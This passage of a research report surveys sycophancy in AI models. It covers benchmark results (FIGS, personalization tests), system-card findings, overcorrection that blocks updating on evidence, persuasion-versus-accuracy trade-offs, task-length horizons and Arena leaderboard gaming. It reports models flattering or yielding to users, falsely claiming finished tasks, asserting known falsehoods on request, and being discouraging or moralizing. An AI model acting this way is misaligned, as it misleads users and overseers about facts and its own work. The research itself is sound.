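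| Model | Yielding: ordinary → accuracy first | Coldness: ordinary → accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2% → 0.8% | 26.4% → 40.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% → 3.1% | 0.9% → 15.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2% → 7.3% | 1.8% → 12.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.8% → 7.2% | 0.9% → 25.5% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% → 16.2% | 5.5% → 8.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7% → 22.3% | 4.5% → 9.1% |
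| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% → 7.4% | 5.5% → 41.8% |

With the ordinary prompt, most models yielded often and were rarely cold. The most common failure was giving in to pressure without new evidence, which happened in a third of conversations on average. Nearly all failures (94%) came after the assistant's first reply, so a test with only one message would have missed them. Models failed most often in conversations about family and friends and least often in conversations about science and technology.

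The instruction to put accuracy first greatly reduced yielding in every model. The models could evidently avoid yielding in most of these conversations but did not do so by default. All eight also became colder, though the increase for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 was small enough to be due to chance. About half of the cold replies under this instruction were serious failures, such as a reply that ignored the person who had written.

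Much of this coldness was avoidable. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote another prompt that asked for the same firmness but also for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. It cut yielding by roughly half or more on the four models they tested, and no more than two of each model's 110 conversations were cold. GPT-6 Astra, for example, yielded in 8.2% of conversations and was never cold. They adjusted this prompt by hand to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

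The yielding rates do not show how often these models yield in everyday use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke yielding. They wrote two versions of each scenario, and if DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed on only one, they kept that one. This selection put DeepSeek's model at a disadvantage, yet it still yielded less often than five of the others. The standard was also strict, since one undeserved compliment in an email draft could count as a failure. Removing or correcting a clause would have fixed about two-thirds of the failures under the ordinary prompt.

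### When the model knows who is asking

Assistants increasingly receive information about the user along with the question, from a stored profile or earlier conversations. To test whether this makes assistants more sycophantic, Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages for invented users with detailed life histories. In each message, the user invited agreement with a claim that did not deserve it. The researchers used the grader from their audit of preference data to flag replies that failed to challenge the claim.

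Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone other than the apparent user made little difference, so the extra text alone did not cause the increase.

Conversation history had a smaller effect. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.45 points. Conversations with personal content raised it by about two points, even when they came from a different invented user. When a long technical conversation separated the profile from the message, together they raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.42 points, perhaps because the model attended less to the distant profile.

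One of OpenAI's remedies after the GPT-4o incident was to offer more personalization. Letting users choose a blunter personality might reduce flattery, but these results suggest that telling the model more about them could increase it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers leave user profiles out, or summarize them differently, when a task calls for factual correction.

The models also responded to signs that a user did not want to hear disagreement. When given no profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to correction and 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. Users in the first group are presumably the most likely to give a correction a thumbs-down. The effect of the profile was about seven points whether the stakes were medium or high.

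The researchers describe the experiment as a stress test, and as with FIGS, these figures don't estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. The profiles were explicit and relevant, whereas a real assistant's memory may be sparse or wrong.

### How much depends on the developer

The differences between models were much larger than the effect of a profile. Without a profile, the 14 models' rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The models came from five companies, all of which have used human preferences in training. If preference training inevitably produced a certain level of sycophancy, the rates should have been much closer.

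In FIGS, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol yielded in 53.8% of conversations and GPT-6 Astra in 27.4%, and both were cold in only 0.9%. OpenAI published the system cards for these two generations less than two months apart. A developer can therefore release a model that yields about half as often as an earlier one without making it noticeably colder.

Developers' choices must account for a large part of such differences, because developers decide which data to use, which signals to reward and what to test before release. The comparisons do not show which choices matter. The models also differ in size and general ability, and a more knowledgeable model may be less likely to defer to a mistaken user.

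Researchers cannot trace a released model's behaviour to a single stage of training, partly because the system prompt and what the assistant remembers about the user also shape it. In the GPT-4o incident, OpenAI was able to mitigate much of the harm by changing the system prompt before it replaced the model. In FIGS, one instruction reduced Gemini 3.8 Flash's yielding from 64.4% to 7.4% without any training. Researchers could compare stages of training in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 only because the developers had published the intermediate versions, which companies do not normally do for their leading models.

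Results also depend heavily on the test. Some Claude models were close to zero in Meta's experiment, but Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model, failed in about half of its FIGS conversations. Meta scored one reply to one message, while FIGS applied pressure over five messages and counted small lapses.

The measured rate of sycophancy can depend on which model grades the answers. Pulipaka and colleagues repeated an older test, SycEval, which counts an answer as sycophantic if its correctness changes after the user objects. The test flagged 93 of 400 cases when GPT-4o graded the answers, but only 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers.

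### What developers report

Anthropic tests its models for sycophancy before release and publishes the results in system cards. For the September 2026 card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic ran about 4,100 simulated sessions per model. One model played the user and set up the scenario, and Claude Mythos 5 scored the behaviour. The new model was less sycophantic overall than earlier ones and less likely to claim falsely that it had finished a task. But it did worse than Mythos 5 on warmth, and it more often had what Anthropic calls a "wet blanket" tone, meaning it was excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing.

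Claude Sonnet 5, released earlier in 2026, changed in a similar way. Anthropic reported that its sycophancy had "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, while wet-blanket responses had increased slightly. Two releases are too few to establish a trade-off, and the cards do not show that reducing sycophancy caused the change in tone. Still, these changes match the direction of the FIGS results, where models that yielded less under the accuracy prompt also became colder.

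A model can become better at correcting users without becoming more honest in every respect. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic, but it was more willing than recent Claude models to assert something it knew to be false when the deploying company's system prompt asked it to and it judged the harm to be low.

These results are useful mainly for comparing Anthropic's models with each other. The scores depend on the mix of scenarios, many of which are unusual by design, and the judge is a Claude model that might overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging. The results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, about ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1.

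### Resisting users who are right

Overcorrecting for sycophancy can make a model cold, but it can also make the model so resistant to pressure that it ignores good evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured how four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) responded to pressure and to evidence. When a model had answered correctly, a user suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure. When a model had answered wrongly, it received a note with evidence for the correct answer. For instance, a model that had wrongly attributed a violin concerto to Tchaikovsky might receive a note about Max Bruch's violin concerto.

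Before any further training, the two Llama models abandoned more than 70% of their correct answers under pressure, Gemma 3 about 50% and Qwen3 17%. Given evidence, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers on average. They did so less often when the same evidence was presented as the user's opinion ("I think...") than when it was presented as a reference note, so deference to users can't be the only reason the models change their answers.

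Ma and colleagues then used DPO to teach the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, this reduced yielding in Llama 3.1 by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced how often the model corrected wrong answers when given a reference note, by 53.7 points. If every training example ends with the model keeping its answer, the model can fit them all by never changing an answer. After this training, the Llama and Gemma models yielded less on all four datasets, but on three of them each model also corrected wrong answers less often. Qwen3, which had rarely yielded before, yielded more on all four.

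Training on examples of both resisting pressure and accepting evidence worked better. Llama 3.1's yielding on the fact-checking dataset fell by 26.4 points, and it corrected wrong answers slightly more often. But in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, the two skills still did not both improve. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components drive both yielding to pressure and accepting evidence, which may explain why training against one tends to weaken the other.

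This kind of stubbornness did not appear in FIGS. In some of its scenarios, the user presents valid new evidence partway through, and all eight models took it into account, even when told to put accuracy first. Larger models may be better at distinguishing evidence from pressure, or an instruction may do less damage than retraining. The result is reassuring about the leading models of September 2026, but it does not show that a developer could safely train them much harder not to yield to pressure.

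A poor test could also push developers towards this mistake. SYCON Bench, an older test, counts how often a model changes sides during a conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues applied its scoring method to 55 conversations in which the user supplied good evidence and the assistant should have changed its position. The method recorded a change of side in 25 of them, so training a model to lower that score would penalize it for responding to good evidence.

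## Comparing social skill with task competence

Tests of sycophancy measure how a model behaves under social pressure, but they can't show whether its social skill is growing faster than its competence, partly because the two are measured in different units. Suppose an agent's success rate on software tasks rises from 2% to 4%, while the average change of opinion it produces in a conversation rises from 8 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. Competence appears to be growing faster if we compare percentage increases (100% versus 50%), but social skill appears to be growing faster if we compare points gained (four versus two). Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but can't measure how many times better it is.

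### What would count as a gap

One way to compare social skill with task competence is to measure both against human performance. Judges can choose between a model's performance and a person's, which gives a win rate for both conversation and work. The comparison is fair only if the human opponents are similarly skilled at what they're asked to do, since it is easier to beat a student at small talk than an architect at drawing up plans.

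Researchers can also compare the two abilities by changing one thing about a model and checking whether each improves or declines. If a training method makes a model more persuasive and less accurate, it has widened the gap, whatever the units of measurement.

The most direct comparison measures social skill and task competence on the same answers. The gap is the share of answers that people accept as correct minus the share that are correct. The figures in this table are hypothetical.

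| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 88% |
| Correct answers that people accept | 80% | 92% |
| Wrong answers that people accept | 55% | 75% |
| All answers that people accept | 70% | 90% |
| Gap between acceptance and correctness | 10 points | 2 points |
| Answers that are wrong and accepted | 22% | 9% |

Competence is now almost as high as approval here, and users of the newer model accept far fewer wrong answers in total. But when the newer model makes a mistake, users are more likely to miss it. The same data could support the claim that the gap has almost closed or the claim that the model has become more misleading.

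Measuring this over several years would require people to judge each generation of models on the same questions. Most of the evidence is less direct.

### Copying a stronger model's manner

In 2023, many developers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that this improved the models' style, persona and ability to follow instructions much more than their factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowdworkers had trouble seeing the clear differences between the imitations and the originals.

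This is good historical evidence that a model can learn to appear competent much faster than it becomes competent. The reason may be that every training answer displays ChatGPT's manner, while each contains only a few facts, and learning those does not help the model answer questions about others. But the imitation models learned from example answers, not from raters' choices, so the result shows that style is easy to learn and that raters can mistake it for ability, but does not show that preference training causes the problem.

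### Passing as human

In the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 online workers. Judges chatted with both the person and the machine at once for up to five minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed as the human in 73% of games when its prompt told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. It passed in 36% when the prompt only gave it some background information and told it to convince the judge. The persona instructions raised Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate from 38% to 56%. The persona did not add to what either model knew, so its effect cannot come from better knowledge or reasoning.

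Judges tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. They made small talk in 61% and asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences in 50%. Their most common reasons for their verdicts concerned linguistic style and the flow of the conversation. Some chose a partner as the human because it had made an error or didn't know something, and verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. A model can therefore do better on this test by hiding its competence.

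Jones and Bergen's *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. Judges relied mainly on linguistic style and on social and emotional traits. GPT-3.5 passed in 20% of games, while ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, passed in 22%.

However, the judges were asked which partner seemed human, not which one they liked or whose advice they would take. A model can be popular without seeming human. GPT-4o with no persona passed in only 21% of the 2025 games, though ChatGPT's users liked its usual manner. Preference training may even make a model easier to recognize as an AI, because people want an assistant to be more polite and knowledgeable than a typical stranger.

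### Persuasion and accuracy

Persuasion offers a better comparison because researchers can measure opinion change and factual accuracy in the same conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a position before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

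One experiment closely resembles preference training. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the participant's mind. At every turn, a Llama model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive earlier conversations. The table shows, in percentage points, how these and other differences affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

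| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Ten times the computing power in pretraining, same later training | +1.8 | increased |

Persuasion rose and accuracy fell with both the reward model and the newer GPT-4o. Making the model larger while keeping its later training the same improved both persuasion and accuracy, so more capable models do not have to become more persuasive at the expense of accuracy. The divergence comes from the later training, though only OpenAI knows what it changed between its two versions of GPT-4o.

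Instructions could also make models more persuasive but less accurate. Telling the models to argue with facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, and increased persuasion by 27% over a basic instruction to be persuasive. But it cut the share of accurate claims by the newer GPT-4o from 78% to 62%. That model made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation under this instruction and fewer than ten under the others. It therefore made at least roughly twice as many accurate claims, and at least four times as many inaccurate ones.

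The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The models apparently persuaded people by supplying a lot of relevant information, and became less accurate because they supplied so much. A developer might therefore be able to fact-check the claims and keep most of the persuasive effect.

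These participants also did not judge quality, and whether a conversation changed someone's mind does not show whether they liked it. But the experiments show that optimizing a model for its effect on people can make it less accurate.

### Paid projects and long tasks

The evidence on competence had changed considerably by late 2026. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and measured how often judges considered their work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November 2026. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 17.9%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 20.8%.

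These scores are in effect win rates against people, so they are comparable to the Turing test results. In 2025, GPT-4.5 with a persona beat real people at seeming human 73% of the time, while the best agent matched professionals on 2.5% of projects, a difference of about 70 percentage points. By this measure the gap must have narrowed since then, because even a model that passed as human every time would be less than 60 points ahead of Fable 5.2's score on paid work.

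That conclusion depends on the persona, however. Without it, GPT-4.5 passed in only 36% of games, which makes the 2025 gap about 34 points. Measured from that baseline, the gap would have grown if a current model could pass without a persona more than about 75% of the time.

Judges' impressions also affect the Remote Labor Index, so it doesn't measure competence alone. A judge might accept a project because it looks impressive and miss its faults. But the agents of October 2025 already wrote fluent, confident prose, and judges still rejected 97.5% of their projects. Better presentation is therefore unlikely to explain a rise in the acceptance rate to 41.3%.

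The comparison is also unfair to competence in one respect, because it sets a five-minute chat against a whole project. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, measures how success depends on a task's length. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced its measure, the time horizon, which METR calculates in three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR records how long they take when they succeed.
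2. The model attempts the same tasks several times.
3. A curve relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

The number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. The model also does not succeed half the time on every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

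The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, when Jones and Bergen published their result. A model with that horizon would complete well over half of METR's five-minute tasks. The gap between models' social skill and their task competence in 2025 was therefore much smaller, and perhaps absent, for tasks as short as the conversation.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold in a year.

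The doubling time is more reliable than the horizon itself. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

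### How automatic checks supply the missing signal

Verifiable rewards probably explain much of this progress. How a program looks can influence a rater but doesn't affect its test results. Tests can also run millions of times, including on problems that no rater has time to assess.

Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly 2% of the time, and its wrong solutions look more appealing than its correct ones. Under the reweighting formula from the theory section, training at β = 5 with the raters from the earlier worked example who spot 20% of errors lowers the success rate to 0.6%. With the raters who spot 40% of errors, training raises it to 9%. With an automatic check that gives one point to correct solutions and none to wrong ones, training raises it to 75%. The size of this last increase depends on how many points a correct solution earns, but the check raises the success rate however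 hard the solution is for a person to judge.

The check still has to be thorough, unlike the two easy tests in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. The model must also already solve the problem occasionally.

Trends across many benchmarks fit this account. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, compared models from before and after the 2024 arrival of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. It found a sudden jump and then progress two to three times as fast on three of four measures. Those three were a general capability index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, and all rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

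The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It came from WeirdML, a coding benchmark that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, though the benchmark also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Developers made other changes at the same time, such as letting models use more computing power to answer each question, so the trends can't show how much of the acceleration came from verifiable rewards.

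### Work that no program can mark

The gains are harder to see where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two such tests from METR's November report. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

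Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated the work of models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. A verbal scale with a few steps cannot show whether this improvement was as fast as the progress in coding.

Results from real workplaces are similarly mixed. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents were speeding up the company's research and where their performance was still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without human help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

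Those failures don't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work, because code is usually easy to test. METR points out that real work often depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or a familiar codebase, while its own tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people assess the work as a whole than when it is scored automatically.

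Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to quantify the difference. At an 80% success rate, METR-style estimates for comparable models were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived those estimates from scores on Epoch AI's general capability index, not from METR tests of the same models, so the ratios are rough. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that is right, the 3.6-month doubling time overstates how quickly competence at ordinary work is growing.

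Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its capability index, real tasks from its staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence that the gains go beyond what a program can check, because its judges assess whole projects. A rise from 2.5% to 41.3% would be hard to explain if the models had improved only at passing automatic tests. But Fable 5.2 still fell short of the professional on most projects.

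Where people or models have to judge the work, approval may still not match competence. For AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Anthropic reports each model's percentage score on a rubric and an Elo rating based on head-to-head comparisons of answers. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon all scored between 61% and 62% on the rubric, but their Elo ratings were 1800, 1669 and 1611. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5 would win about 75% of comparisons with Gemini despite a slightly lower rubric score. The Elo differences may reflect better presentation or useful qualities that the rubric leaves out.

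### Winning approval and supporting people well

"Social skill" can mean winning approval by pleasing people with an answer. It can also mean supporting people well, a quite different ability that leaves them better off, for example calmer, better informed or back on good terms with a friend.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, people gave higher ratings to chatbots that approved of their behaviour, but were less likely to apologize or admit fault afterwards. Those who needed to repair the relationship had therefore rated worse help more highly. The eight models in the FIGS tests likewise often gave in to users without being cold to them.

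Good support is therefore better understood as a kind of task competence. Its standard doesn't depend on how the person rates the conversation, though it is hard to apply. A developer would have to find out weeks later how people were doing and compare them with others who had received different help or none. *RLVER* used the mood of simulated users as a reward, but this can't supply that information because mood at the end of a conversation is much closer to approval.

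Researchers can measure a model's effects on people after a delay. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their opinions remained. They measured whether persuasion lasted, not whether it benefited participants, but researchers could use the same design to test whether advice helps people.

High ratings for warmth or empathy give little reason by themselves to think that models have become better at supporting people than at writing software. The models may have improved mainly at the part of support that users notice immediately.

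### Where the thesis may still hold

The thesis fits 2023 and early 2024 better than late 2026. In the earlier period, developers relied heavily on example answers and raters' preferences, and crowdworkers had trouble seeing how much less capable imitation models were than the models they imitated. Even then, competence was improving steadily on Epoch AI's measures, so the claim that approval improved faster rests on a few studies rather than a measured trend.

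How models' social skill compared with their task competence in 2025 depended on the length of the work. Models could already pass as human in a short chat and complete many short programming tasks, but they failed nearly all the freelance projects.

The thesis is now hard to defend for mathematics and well-specified programming, where competence has grown extremely quickly and developers can reward it directly. Researchers still can't prove that competence has grown faster than approval skill, because there is no series like METR's that measures approval on a fixed scale. Arena rankings track users' preferences over time, but only relative to other models. Social tests also have less room for improvement, because a model that already passes as human more often than real people do has little left to gain, while METR can keep adding longer tasks.

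The thesis is most plausible where people judge an answer immediately but discover its consequences late or never, such as in personal advice, political argument, and technical questions from people who can't check the reply. Verifiable rewards offer little protection in these cases. In OLMo 3, agreement with users on contested questions even rose during the training stage that used such rewards.

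A single request can involve both kinds of task. If someone asks whether to leave their job, a model may correctly calculate how long their savings will last and, in the same reply, assure them without good reason that their manager is entirely to blame.

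## Judging a model by talking to it

Most people form their opinion of a model by chatting with it. They can quickly tell whether it understands requests, explains things clearly and is pleasant to use. They learn much less about how often it is wrong, because an error can change their opinion only if they notice it.

If a model answers 5% of questions wrongly, someone who asks it 20 questions has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, even if they would notice every one. Someone who notices only one error in five has an 82% chance of noticing none, and still a 67% chance if the model is wrong twice as often. Noticing no mistakes in 20 answers is therefore weak evidence about which of the two models someone has been using.

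### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Pooling many people's impressions removes much of this luck. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt, a website whose votes appeared earlier in this report as preference data. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, later became LMArena, and changed its name to Arena in January 2026. A user types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings.

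Arena fits the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes, as developers do when they train a reward model, except that each model gets one rating instead of each answer getting one score. The ratings use the scale familiar from chess:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(rating of A − rating of B)/400))

One point of reward-model score corresponds to about 174 points on this scale.

If a feature such as a friendlier opening wins 60% of contests between otherwise equal answers, a model whose answers always have it beats one whose answers never do with odds of 1.5 to one. Its rating is then higher by 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If the second model's answers have the feature half the time, the first wins 55% of contests and leads by about 35 points.

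Accuracy can affect a model's rating much less than a friendly opening does. Suppose model A is right on 90% of questions and model B on 80%, and their errors are independent. A alone is right on 18% of questions, and B alone on 8%. If voters always spot the error in those cases and otherwise choose at random, A wins 55% of contests and leads by 35 rating points. If they spot it only 20% of the time, A wins 51% and leads by 7 points. B makes twice as many mistakes as A, but in this second case they lower its rating only a tenth as much as lacking the friendly opening does.

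The gap between first and second place in November 2026 was also seven points. According to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 1520. The model in 29th place had 1482, and on this scale the leader would beat it in only about 56% of their contests.

Chance alone can produce such gaps. With 1,000 votes against an equally strong opponent, a model's rating has a margin of error of about 22 points either way. Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks the margins of error allow.

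### Controlling for style

In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group behind the site, tried to explain why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) expanded the formula to include four features of each answer: its length and how many headers, lists and bold passages it had.

P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + … + γ₄z₄)

Each z is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and each γ is the weight voters give that feature. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a 20-token gap counts for little between answers of 500 and 520 tokens but much more between answers of 20 and 40. The γ terms account for style, so the strengths should reflect whatever else influenced the votes.

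Length had the largest weight, at 0.249. Lists, headers and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one unit longer would win 56% of otherwise equal contests, which is worth about 43 rating points. Correcting for these features moved several models a long way on the leaderboard, which allowed models to share a rank in this version.

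| Model | Ordinary rank | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |

The top model stayed first after the correction for style, so style does not fully explain the rankings. LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Answers that work through a problem step by step are longer, and the steps may also make them more accurate, so correcting for length can remove some real merit. The correction also doesn't remove the effect of unmeasured features, such as confidence or flattery.

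Chen, Chiang and colleagues (2025) later added emojis and emotional tone to the analysis in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but those win rates don't account for which model wrote the answer or how long it was. In the full regression, the weights for tone were small (0.03 for very positive and −0.03 for neutral, against 0.24 for length), and emojis had practically no effect. These votes suggest that people reward a positive tone, but much less than they reward length. One exception is that very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them and prefer the harsher answer.

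### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model and cited an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which ranked second. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the version Meta released ranked 32nd.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta denied training on test sets and blamed uneven quality elsewhere on early technical problems with services hosting the models.

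Style control lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth place, so length and formatting seem to explain little of the gap between it and the released version, which ranked 32nd. The rest could come from its tone, other features that please voters, or better answers. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version on an index built from benchmark scores, where it was 15th of the 101 models tracked at the time, but has no entry for the experimental one. The case shows that a developer can move a model about 30 places by tuning it for voters, but not whether its competence also changed.

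### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million contests and identified 27 private Meta variants on the site in the month before the Llama 4 release. A developer could test many variants under code names and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site.

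Choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who keeps only the best score benefits from noise. If 27 identical variants each had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, which shrinks to nothing as new votes come in after release. This estimate is more convincing than the much larger gains suggested by Singh and colleagues, whose figures come from a simulation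 and are inconsistent, with about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

Luck is only part of the advantage, though. Some variants please voters more than others, and their lead will persist as new votes come in. Arena argues that a lasting gain must come from a substantially better model, and that it's good to help developers find their best one. This assumes that the model voters like most is the best. Testing 27 variants and keeping the favourite is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models, with the voters as the reward model, so it selects for whatever voters reward.

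Singh and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena requests with an AI judge, the model's win rate against a small Llama model rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Training on Arena data made the model much better at answering Arena's kind of request, in the judge's opinion, but showed no gain in broad knowledge.

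Arena objects that ArenaHard has no human voters and does not represent the live site, and the result is indeed not a measured gain in Arena rating. The model may also have learned to answer Arena users' requests more usefully, which MMLU would not detect. But developers have a practical reason to train this way, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts users submitted in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

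### Arena in late 2026

Arena has tightened several rules since then. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires at least 1,000 votes before a model gets a rating. If those votes were cast before the model's release, the rating stays "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. A developer that wants a rating before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The Maverick entry would not have met this requirement. Developers may still test multiple private variants, and Arena gives them conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

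Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* also records better filtering. Arena removes votes from users with abnormal voting patterns, limits repeated prompts, and drops conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity. Since November 2025 it has published a separate ranking for the 5.5% of prompts that require the most expertise. The ordinary text ratings now include style control.

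Some of the biases Arena has found are unrelated to the answers. In 2026 it began turning a tenth of ordinary one-model chats into contests partway through. Voters in these contests favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both biases by adding a term to the formula, as it does for style.

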